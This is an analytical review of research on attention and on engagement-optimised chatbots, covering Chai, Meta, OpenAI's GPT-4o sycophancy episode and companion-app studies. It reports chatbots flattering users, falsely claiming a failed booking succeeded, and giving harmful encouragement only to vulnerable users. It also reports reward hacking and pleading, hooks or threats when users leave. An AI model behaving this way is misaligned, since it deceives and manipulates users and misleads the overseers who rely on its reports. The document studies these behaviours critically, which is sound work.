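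This is the best evidence against the idea that inattentive children simply gravitate to social media. It doesn't prove that social media caused the inattention, because something else, such as trouble at school, could have led to both. The effect was also small for any one child. Since the study compared amounts of use, it can't separate the effects of feed design from those of everything else children do on social media, including messaging friends late at night.

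### Faster turnover of public topics

In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (2019), Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues measured how quickly the public moves from one topic to another. The average time a hashtag stayed among the 50 most used on Twitter fell from 17.5 hours in 2013 to 11.9 hours in 2016. The most popular hashtags reached roughly the same peaks as before, but rose and fell faster.

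To explain this, the researchers built a mathematical model in which topics compete for a fixed amount of attention. In simplified form:

growth of a topic = r × current volume × (1 − boredom − competition)

In the researchers' model, people copy what others are posting, so a topic with more posts attracts still more. People get bored with a topic as they consume material about it, though they gradually forget that material. The topic also faces more competition as the volume of posts about everything else grows. When the researchers raised the rate at which people produce and consume posts, simulated topics rose and fell faster but peaked at the same height, as they had on Twitter. The number of tweets using the top hashtags had also risen, from 2 million a week in late 2013 to 4 million by the end of 2016.

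The model reproduces the acceleration without a ranking algorithm. Twitter began ranking its main timeline only in 2016, the last year of the data, so ranking can't explain the earlier part of the decline. The same trend appears in a century of books and four decades of Hollywood ticket sales, mostly from before social media feeds. It doesn't appear in Wikipedia traffic or scientific citations. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues think these may depend less on popularity.

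Engagement optimisation could still make collective attention shift faster by getting people to post and read more. But the study doesn't test that, and it distinguishes collective attention from the individual attention that psychologists measure. If a million people each follow one story closely one evening and another the next, collective attention shifts quickly even though nobody is distracted.

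### Have attention spans shrunk?

In 2017 a BBC journalist looked for the research behind the popular claim that the average human attention span fell from 12 seconds in 2000 to 8 seconds, shorter than a goldfish's, and couldn't find any. The claim had spread after Microsoft's Canadian branch printed the figures in a 2015 marketing report, citing a website called Statistic Brain. The idea of a single attention span also makes little sense, since the same teenager may give up on a textbook after a minute and play a video game for three hours.

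Results from a standard concentration test don't show a general decline. *Is there a Flynn effect for attention?* (Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig, 2024) combined scores from 1990 to 2021 and found that adults had improved. Children's overall performance hadn't changed, although they worked faster and made more mistakes. Such tests last only a few minutes and offer few distractions, so they measure how well people can concentrate when they try, while Mark's logs measure what people do on an ordinary working day. Adults may still be able to concentrate as well as before but do it less often.

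The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt has gone much further, writing of "the global destruction of the human ability to pay attention". The evidence doesn't come close to supporting that. Brown replies that only about a third of American adults say they use TikTok, and lists earlier scares over comic books, television and computers. Those scares are a reason to be cautious about new alarms, but they don't show that this one is false. Castelo and colleagues' result suggests, more modestly, that many people would concentrate a little better with less constant access to the internet.

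### The experiment that would settle it

To test whether engagement optimisation itself fragments attention, researchers would need to randomly assign people to two versions of the same app, with the same supply of videos, that differ only in how they choose among them. One version would rank videos by predicted engagement, and the other by something else, such as what users said they wanted to see. After several months, both groups would take tests of concentration and memory for intentions, and their phones would record how often they switched between apps.

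The researchers would also need to decide whether to control how long people use the app. If they did not, the group with the engagement-based ranking would probably use it more. Any harm might then come from the extra hours, in which case a daily limit could prevent it. If further groups all had to use the app for the same length of time, any remaining difference between them would have to come from the choice of videos. Other groups could keep the engagement-based ranking but get longer videos or no notifications, which would show how much those features matter.

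No published experiment appears to have done this. The trial of chronological feeds during the 2020 election had much of the right design, but it didn't measure concentration. Castelo and colleagues measured concentration but removed the whole mobile internet. Barton and Smyth isolated the pace of switching, but only in a brief session with a small group. A social media company could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply by adding a five-minute attention test to one of its long-running A/B tests.

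## How are chatbots trained to keep people talking?

A social media feed chooses among existing posts, but a chatbot writes something new for every user, so its maker can use engagement data to shape individual replies. An A/B test compares two chatbots only as a whole, while a reward model can score millions of individual replies. Companies use those scores to select replies or to train the chatbot itself.

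Engagement has influenced chatbot training in at least three ways. Chai Research, which runs a companion chatbot app, trained a reward model to predict whether users would keep talking. Meta paid annotators to choose the more engaging of two replies, then checked each new model against what users did. OpenAI rewarded the kinds of replies users approved of.

### What a reward model does

A language model builds a reply by drawing one likely word after another, partly at random, so it can answer the same message in many ways. A reward model, usually a language model adapted to produce a number instead of text, scores a possible reply to a conversation.

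To train one, companies often show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the scores to people's choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made as closely as possible.

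The company can then generate several replies to each message and send only the highest-scoring one. Alternatively, it can use reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely.

This procedure does not by itself favour engagement. The reward model learns to predict whatever the training data records, such as which answers to medical questions nurses chose or which chatbot replies users responded to.

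### Chai: rewarding replies that get an answer

Chai's app lets people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) explain how the company made these characters more engaging in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. Chai started with GPT-J, a freely available language model that is tiny by current standards, and trained it further on novels because training on ordinary conversations had made it bland.

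The company labelled old replies automatically. A reply counted as engaging (y = 1) if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and as unengaging (y = 0) otherwise. With K set to 1, any answer from the user was enough, though a value of 2 worked better. Nobody had to rate anything, so Chai could collect labels by the million. The reward model R then learned to estimate:

R(reply) = probability that y = 1, given the reply and the conversation so far

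For each new message, the chatbot wrote N candidate replies, usually four, and the app sent the one with the highest R. This method, called best-of-N sampling, left the chatbot unchanged.

Suppose a user writes that she has quarrelled with her sister and is about to go to bed. The chatbot produces the four replies below, shown with hypothetical scores from two reward models. One model predicts whether she will keep talking, and the other whether she will do so without pressing "retry" to get a different reply.

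| Candidate reply | Keeps talking | Keeps talking, no retry |
|---|---|---|
| "Sleep well. You could call her tomorrow." | 35% | 34% |
| "Sisters argue sometimes." | 45% | 36% |
| "What did she say that hurt the most?" | 80% | 74% |
| "Don't go yet. I have a secret to tell you." | 88% | 70% |

The app sends the reply about a secret if it uses the first reward model, but with the second it asks what hurt the most, because the reply about a secret annoys more people. Both models score the end of a conversation as a failure, so the app wouldn't send a reply that lets her go to sleep under either one.

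A small increase in the chance that a user responds to each chatbot reply can make conversations much longer. If that chance is 90%, the average user sends 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 messages. If it rises to about 93.3%, the average is 15.

In an A/B test by Chai, a reward model trained on 12 million examples to predict whether users would continue made conversations 51% longer than having no reward model. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 70%, but the largest gain in its detailed results is 54%, and that test also switched to a different chatbot. Using ten times as many training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain, while making the reward model ten times larger added only 5. An app with many users therefore has an advantage over a new competitor, which can't easily buy that much data.

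Irvine and colleagues also followed new users for 30 days to measure retention. They compared three reward models with having none:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

According to the abstract, longer conversations lead to higher retention, but the link seems weaker in these results. Avoiding replies that people rejected barely lengthened conversations, yet it raised retention about twice as much as predicting whether people would continue did. Each retention figure is uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points, so the difference between the first two rows is probably real, but the difference between the last two could be due to chance.

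This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that people's decisions to come back are better evidence of what they want than their decisions to carry on. Pressing retry suggests mild dissatisfaction with a reply, and Chai learned something useful from it. But people can also return out of habit or loneliness, and users in the experiment weren't asked why they came back.

Irvine and colleagues treated use as a sign of enjoyment, assuming that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and return more often. They measured conversation length, retries, star ratings and retention, but not whether users felt less lonely or slept less. Conversation length also depended on more than what the chatbot said, since adding a one-second delay to replies made conversations 3% shorter.

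### CharacterFlywheel: fifteen models at Meta

Meta has applied a more elaborate process to the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive models that Meta built from its Llama 3.1 model between January 2024 and April 2025. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it.

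For each new model, Meta sampled recent conversations and removed material that failed its privacy and safety filters. Annotators compared possible replies, and Meta trained a reward model on their choices. It used the reward model to select good examples for the chatbot to imitate, and then to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning. If the new model passed internal tests, Meta compared it with the existing one in a week-long A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. Conversations with the new model then supplied data for the next one.

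The A/B tests used two measures of engagement:

breadth = average over all users of (periods in which the user engaged ÷ periods in the test)

depth = total engagement ÷ number of users who engaged at all

A period could be a day, for example. Engagement in the second formula could be any running total, such as messages sent, and Nie and colleagues don't specify which one Meta used.

Depth leaves out people who never engage during the test, which can make it misleading. Suppose four people take part in a seven-day test, and a new version puts Cara off without changing anyone else's behaviour:

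| User | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 days, 140 messages | 7 days, 140 messages |
| Ben | 2 days, 20 messages | 2 days, 20 messages |
| Cara | 1 day, 5 messages | No use |
| Dev | No use | No use |
| Breadth | 36% | 32% |
| Depth | 55 messages | 80 messages |

Depth rises by 45% when casual users leave, even though nobody talks more. A company that tracked only depth would mistake this loss for an improvement, so it makes sense that Meta also tracked a second measure.

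Seven of the eight models after launch improved both breadth and depth. Version 14 had the largest gain in breadth, at 8.8%, and raised depth by 11.2%. Another version had the largest gain in depth, at 19.4%. Meta published only relative changes, but if the average person had been using the characters two days a week, an 8.8% gain in breadth would mean roughly one extra day every six weeks.

Some of the improvement came from pictures rather than more engaging conversation. Letting users ask for pictures raised breadth by 1.7%. The next version, in which characters also sent pictures without being asked, raised it another 2.1%, though that version included other changes.

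### What Meta rewarded and what it measured

Annotators saw a character's description and the conversation so far, and ranked two replies by how engaging they were. These preferences were the main reward in training. Annotators also flagged repetitive replies and unnecessary refusals. Engagement was therefore measured in two ways, through human judgements of individual replies and through records of what users did with the finished model.

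Meta also trained models to predict signals from users, such as whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. It decided not to use these predictions as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often ignored a helpful clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up only to the final answer, so the predictions favoured long-winded answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, so the predictions favoured flattery. Meta used only the continuation and thumbs-up predictions, as extra scores when ranking candidate replies for the chatbot to imitate.

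CharacterFlywheel is therefore weaker evidence of direct optimisation than Chai's experiment, but stronger evidence that a large company organised a chatbot's whole development around engagement, since Nie and colleagues state this as their goal. They chose one reinforcement learning method over another partly because it increased breadth by 1.5% more.

Many of the changes probably made the characters better as well as more engaging. By version 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions had fallen from 26.6% to 5.8%. Needless refusals eventually fell from over 20% to under 5%. Meta also largely fixed a fault that made characters answer Hindi speakers in English. Other changes are harder to judge. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, which could mean that the characters became better company or that they flattered users more.

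The characters may have gained what Kleinberg and colleagues call value, span or moreishness, but Meta's engagement measures can't show how much of each. The main results cover engagement, tone, refusals, instruction following and standard benchmarks, but not loneliness, emotional dependence, well-being or whether people wished they had talked less. A one-week test would also miss an attachment that takes months to form.

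### Why version 12 failed

Version 12 scored very well on Meta's reward model but did badly with users. On prompts from users' conversations, the reward model preferred version 12's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for a typical successful version. In the A/B test, engagement breadth hardly changed and engagement depth fell by 2.9%.

An earlier warning sign was that the reward model preferred version 12 only 43.7% of the time on prompts from Meta's internal testers. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards kinds of replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. The chatbot's use of emojis had also risen sharply. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because the score kept rising during training after it had stopped tracking what it was meant to measure.

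Meta responded by trying to keep this preference rate below 65%, and engagement grew again in the next three versions. The limit protects the company from a chatbot that scores well but bores people. It wouldn't prevent Meta from releasing a chatbot that scored moderately well and made people dependent, because that chatbot might also increase engagement, which is Meta's goal.

### Training a chatbot to win hearts

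A user's approval might seem a safer target than conversation length, since people choose whether to give it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on users of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant. They trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a "love" reaction, a heart that users add to only about one reply in 1,000.

Han and colleagues chose hearts, a sign of approval, partly because they correlated with retention. When the share of a new user's replies that received a heart was 10 percentage points higher on the first day, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher. This correlation doesn't establish that approval caused users to return.

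They then trained three chatbots with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight increased hearts by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one. The chatbots became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

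The chatbots also learned to say goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. In the most heavily trained version, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

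A company can train a chatbot on users' approval, chosen because it correlates with retention, and end up with a chatbot that steers conversations towards an end. Critics of engagement optimisation would predict the opposite. Whether training on approval makes a chatbot more absorbing depends on when users give that approval and what they are reacting to.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

Training on user approval pushed an OpenAI chatbot towards sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which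 had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose an honest reply to a bad business plan scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.82 to 0.66. Raising approval's share to 50% puts the flattering reply ahead, at 0.75 to 0.70, so training now favours flattery even though users' tastes haven't changed. OpenAI hasn't published the weightings it actually uses.

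OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The New York Times reported that engineers had produced many candidate versions for release and narrowed them down using tests of intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH, which also brought them back daily. One team objected to HH's tone, finding it too eager to prolong conversations and too lavish with praise.

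Approval helped to shape the model during training, while daily return visits counted in favour of releasing it. OpenAI says that A/B testers liked the model and that such tests look at "usage patterns", but it doesn't mention return visits specifically. The claim about return visits comes from employees who spoke to the Times.

Even if their account is right, it doesn't prove that flattery brought people back, because the update also changed ChatGPT's memory and gave it fresher data, and the A/B test compared whole versions. Experiments that vary only flattery provide better evidence of its effects on users. The episode shows that good engagement figures can outweigh a specific warning from staff. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process at the time, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

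OpenAI first changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then withdrew HH and returned to GG, a version from late March. This removed the most extreme flattery but not all of it, because GG was also one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had said were too sycophantic. The company kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

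OpenAI had also relied on users' preferences before April. It trained GPT-4o on the results of head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), quoted in ziyunli's blog post *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Early versions that relied heavily on these comparisons did little better on internal tests of science or reasoning. But people liked GPT-4o so much that engineers kept using them in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that overusing the comparisons could make the model unsafe.

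### A safer model and a target for daily users

Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023. Some colleagues objected. Until then, they had judged their work by whether the technology impressed people. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend.

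In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to OpenAI's internal messages. He wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

This is good evidence for the second step in the critics' argument, that the company tracks a measure of use, but weaker evidence for the third, that staff made particular choices to raise it. OpenAI could have pursued more daily users by making ChatGPT faster or more accurate, and Newsday reported that Altman asked for better speed and reliability, as well as personalisation, in his "code red" memo in December. But in his message, Turley directly linked the target to complaints about a less validating model.

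OpenAI has since let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds, and it took account of users who missed GPT-4o's conversational style when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, according to Fortune (2026). The company set 13 February 2026 as the date for retiring GPT-4o, which only 0.1% of users were still choosing each day. Some of them begged Altman to keep it. Like setting a time limit, setting the tone lets users choose before a conversation starts, but someone who wants constant reassurance can still turn the warmth up.

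PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI now wants employees to focus on short-term revenue instead of attracting more users. That could reduce the pressure to raise daily use, or increase it if much of the revenue comes from advertising.

### Learning to manipulate a small minority

A chatbot trained on approval can also learn to treat some users much worse than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users played by other language models. They started with a small Llama model that had already received safety training, had it talk to the simulated users, and trained it on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down those users gave its replies. They repeated this process several times.

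In one setting, users asked a chatbot acting as a therapist to support harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot soon learned to give it. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking system failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of the simulated users reward harmful encouragement. Those users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the therapist. The chatbot learned to give them this encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

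A hypothetical calculation shows why training leads to this result. Suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of sensible advice and 10% approve of harmful encouragement, while among the vulnerable 2% of users, 20% approve of the advice and 90% approve of the encouragement.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 78.8% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
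| Harmful encouragement only for the vulnerable 2% | 80.2% |

The chatbot earns the most approval by targeting the vulnerable users, provided it can recognise them. The advantage is only 1.4 percentage points, so a company looking at average satisfaction would see a slightly better product. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it or knowing that the vulnerable group exists.

Using paid annotators reduces the risk that a chatbot will learn tricks suited to a particular person. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but it usually has no information about the person who will rate its reply. ChatGPT and many companion chatbots, by contrast, can remember what a user has told them.

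Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely reporting that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of travelling instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often detected few problems in the trained models, and the models trained with extra safety examples sometimes scored better than before training.

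The main weakness of the study is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. They admit that one of their settings, in which users enjoy the results of harmful actions and then rate the chatbot more highly, is unrealistic. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. When the researchers optimised over up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. The experiment therefore shows that training for approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in real products or whether training for retention would have the same effect.

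The researchers also found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of the original model. No direct replication with real users appears to have been published, and an experiment that deliberately rewarded harmful advice to vulnerable people would be hard to justify. In related work, Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can make models better at convincing people that wrong answers are right. Han and colleagues studied real users' approval, but they compared kinds of conversation and didn't check whether vulnerable people received different advice.

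A company could check whether its chatbot treats dependent users differently by sending it the same message from pairs of simulated users who differ only in how dependent they seem. Williams and colleagues made such comparisons and easily found a difference, but they knew which traits to vary. Outsiders testing a commercial chatbot would have to guess, because they can't see the training conversations that shaped its behaviour.

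## What do chatbots do that makes them hard to leave?

Users of companion chatbots describe flattery, jealousy, pleas not to go, and messages that arrive while they are out with someone else. A chatbot can come to say "Please don't leave" in at least three ways. The company can write the behaviour into the product, for instance in the hidden instructions that describe a character. Training can reward it, as Chai's reward model would if users tended to answer such pleas. Or the model can learn it from human writing, in which lovers often beg each other to stay. The behaviour alone therefore doesn't prove that a company designed its chatbot to keep people from leaving, though critics often treat it as proof.

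All three look the same in a transcript. To tell them apart, a researcher would need the company's instructions, a comparison of the model before and after training on users' reactions, or access to the model before the company adapted it. Outsiders rarely have any of these. Apps such as Character.AI complicate this further because users write many of the characters themselves.

The behaviours that people most often complain about could each raise use in a different way. The examples are hypothetical.

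| Behaviour | Example | How it could raise use |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | "You were right to walk out." | People return to someone who takes their side |
| Claims of feelings or needs | "I get scared when you're busy." | Users feel they have to reassure the chatbot |
| Appeals at parting | "You're going already?" | Leaving becomes awkward |
| Replies that end with a hook | "There's something I haven't told you." | Users have to answer to find out more |
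| Remembered details | "How did your sister's exam go?" | Users feel known, and would have to start again elsewhere |
| Unprompted messages | "Did you ever finish that film?" | A finished conversation starts again |

### Flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models endorsed users' actions. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, yet the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

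The researchers then tested how such endorsement affects people. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot took the side of a randomly chosen half and disapproved of what the rest had done. Those it supported were afterwards more convinced than the others that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by about half a point.

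People nevertheless preferred the supportive chatbot. They trusted it 6–9% more and rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher, across the experiments that measured these outcomes. Participants trusted advice less when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but the advice changed their minds just as much.

These experiments are good evidence that flattery affects people's judgement, but weaker evidence that it brings them back. Cheng and colleagues asked participants whether they intended to return, but didn't record whether they did. They also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The 13% could therefore mean that flattery attracted people or that criticism put them off. Either way, a company that tracks return visits would have a reason to avoid criticism.

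Of the behaviours in the table, flattery has the strongest evidence of being learned from users' reactions. OpenAI believes its thumbs-up signal contributed to the sycophancy of GPT-4o, one of the models in the study. In a letter to Science quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University called sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of training signals that come from users. Imitation of people seems unlikely to explain all of it, because human responses to a broader set of requests for advice endorsed the person's actions 39% of the time, and the models did so considerably more often.

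But that comparison depends on which humans the models should resemble. Friends, for example, agree more readily than strangers on a forum do. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, the researchers' reply to Meng, accepts that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant.

### Claims of feelings and needs

Machines that seem to need their users predate chatbots. The Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy released in 1996, contained a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Its makers built this need into the toy, which had no engagement data to learn from. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) uses the Tamagotchi to introduce Turkle's argument that people respond to machines that prompt them for care, even when they know the machines understand nothing.

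Chatbots express needs in detail. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, and 13 also shared parts of their chats. One woman said good morning to her companion and told him she loved him, and the chatbot repeatedly asked whether she meant it. When another participant told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He asked what was worrying it.

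This second companion was ChatGPT. Six of the 16 participants had their relationships with general assistants like it, whose makers have less obvious reason to make them needy. The neediness could plausibly come from the romantic role that a user and a chatbot have built up together, combined with what the model has learned from love stories. Training on users' approval might also have contributed, and the interviews aren't enough to separate the two.

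In the study's most alarming case, a Character.AI companion told a woman who wanted to break up with it that it would kill itself if she left. The threat probably came from fiction, since another user had based the character on someone in a book who had a mental illness. The company was still responsible for what its product said to her, but the threat is poor evidence that anyone had optimised the character to keep her.

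In 2025, Character.AI warned people who were about to delete their accounts that they would lose their characters, their chats and "the love that we shared" (quoted in Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*). This message was part of the app's account settings, so it is much better evidence of a deliberate choice by the company than anything a character said in conversation.

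### Goodbyes

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave, in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They ran 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps. A language model played the user for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative.

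On five of the six apps, 37.4% of the answers were manipulative. The share was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth, Flourish, which focuses on mental wellness, gave no manipulative answers, so a companion chatbot doesn't have to behave this way.

The researchers defined manipulation broadly. In the most common type, about a third of the manipulative answers, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might also do. In others, it implied that it would suffer if the user left, pressed the user to answer a question, or described physically holding the user back.

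De Freitas and colleagues found that users of other chatbots said goodbye in only 12–23% of conversations, though in more than half of the longest ones. If goodbyes were as common on the five apps, the chatbot would reply manipulatively to a goodbye in roughly 4–9% of conversations, mostly with the most engaged users.

An experiment measured the effect on 1,161 American adults, who each talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot built on GPT-4. The software then told them to say goodbye, and the chatbot gave one of six randomly chosen replies. Participants could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

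| Answer to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
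| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

Every manipulative answer kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure is an increase of up to 14 times, but that ratio is large because people who got a neutral goodbye wrote almost nothing more. The most effective answer added a little over three messages and about 80 seconds.

That answer worked by raising curiosity rather than enjoyment. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, those who heard that the chatbot had one more thing to say rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with 50–52 for those who got a neutral goodbye. Every group rated how enjoyable it would be to continue at between 56 and 58. It made no difference whether people had been talking for five minutes or fifteen. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the answer adds moreishness without adding value.

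With the other answers, people often stayed to object or to be polite. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative answer, and in three-quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave. One user reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". Anger led people to write more messages but not to stay longer, and guilt had no measurable effect.

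The experiment's results may not reflect ordinary use. Participants said goodbye because the software prompted them to, so many had no other reason to leave. They had also known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and guilt might have a much stronger effect after a year.

The last column of the table matters most for a company's incentives. Pleading and restraint made people more inclined to quit, so a company that cared about retention would have a reason to remove them. The hook did not have this effect. In De Freitas's own data, readers rated the hook as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but didn't hold it against the app. This seems slightly different from what he told Karpas, which was that people are not very good at noticing this kind of manipulation. In the summary of a later talk, De Freitas (2026) adds that curiosity has less effect on people who sense an intent to manipulate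 them.

De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether manipulative farewells come from developers' instructions, optimisation or a side effect of training. The evidence in their audit doesn't clearly point to optimisation. The two most common types of manipulation on the apps were the two least effective in the experiment. The hook, which worked best, appeared in only about 6% of farewells on the five apps. A company that had optimised its farewells to keep people talking should have more hooks and fewer complaints about leaving early.

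Chai also fits the critics' argument poorly, because it published the clearest account of training a chatbot to get replies yet had the lowest rate of the five. Its methods may have changed since 2023, and the researchers tested it through a developer interface that might not select replies as the app does. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they talked to popular characters from the apps' own listings, and many of these were presumably written to be dramatic. Fiction and role-play could account for much of the clinging there, though the companies still choose which characters to display.

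### Hooks in ordinary replies

Some chatbots ask questions that give users a reason to keep replying, long before anyone says goodbye. A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study said her Replika companion asked another question every time she said something. When a man told his companion, Grok, that its words had made him feel better, the chatbot asked him to say more about the feeling, and whether it was "a soft warmth, or just relief".

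Follow-up questions increase use because ignoring them feels rude. Users can also want them, since people who are upset often want someone to ask. Rewarding replies that keep users talking, as Chai did, would encourage such questions, while rewarding approval can discourage them, as Meta's experiment with heart reactions showed. Learning from engagement data is therefore a plausible explanation for constant questions only if the company rewarded replies that kept users talking. Instructing the chatbot to show interest would have the same effect, and the interviews don't establish which was the cause.

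Quarrels can also keep people using a chatbot. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that her AI boyfriend would block her after an argument and that she had to win him back. Arguing quickly used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay for more. The company set the message limit, but it is unknown whether it also wanted the arguments, since jealous quarrels are as common in romantic fiction as pleas to stay.

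### Remembered details

Companies deliberately build memory into chatbots, and it has obvious uses. A chatbot that remembers a user's nut allergy gives better recipes. In a companion chatbot, memory also makes the user feel known. One participant said her companion would suddenly bring up a small detail from days earlier, which made her feel he had really remembered what she told him. Another said that as her Replika adapted to her, it "became more than a tool".

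Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, found similar accounts in Reddit posts that seemed to come from teenagers. They argue that memory gives the relationship a shared past, and they cite earlier research in which users experienced forgotten details and model changes as damage to a relationship rather than as technical faults.

None of these studies switched memory on for some users and off for others, so they can't measure how much memory raises use. A company could easily run such a test. The company would also need to find out what people used the memory for, since the allergy sufferer and the lonely user would probably both return more often.

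### Unprompted messages

The evidence of a commercial purpose is clearest for unprompted messages. In July 2025 Business Insider reported on guidelines from Alignerr, a data-labelling firm helping to train Meta's chatbots to message users first. The work, known as Project Omni, covered the characters that people create in Meta's AI Studio. According to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the guidelines said the project would provide value for users and ultimately help "to improve re-engagement and user retention". Meta confirmed to Business Insider that it was working on the feature (Stuff, 2025).

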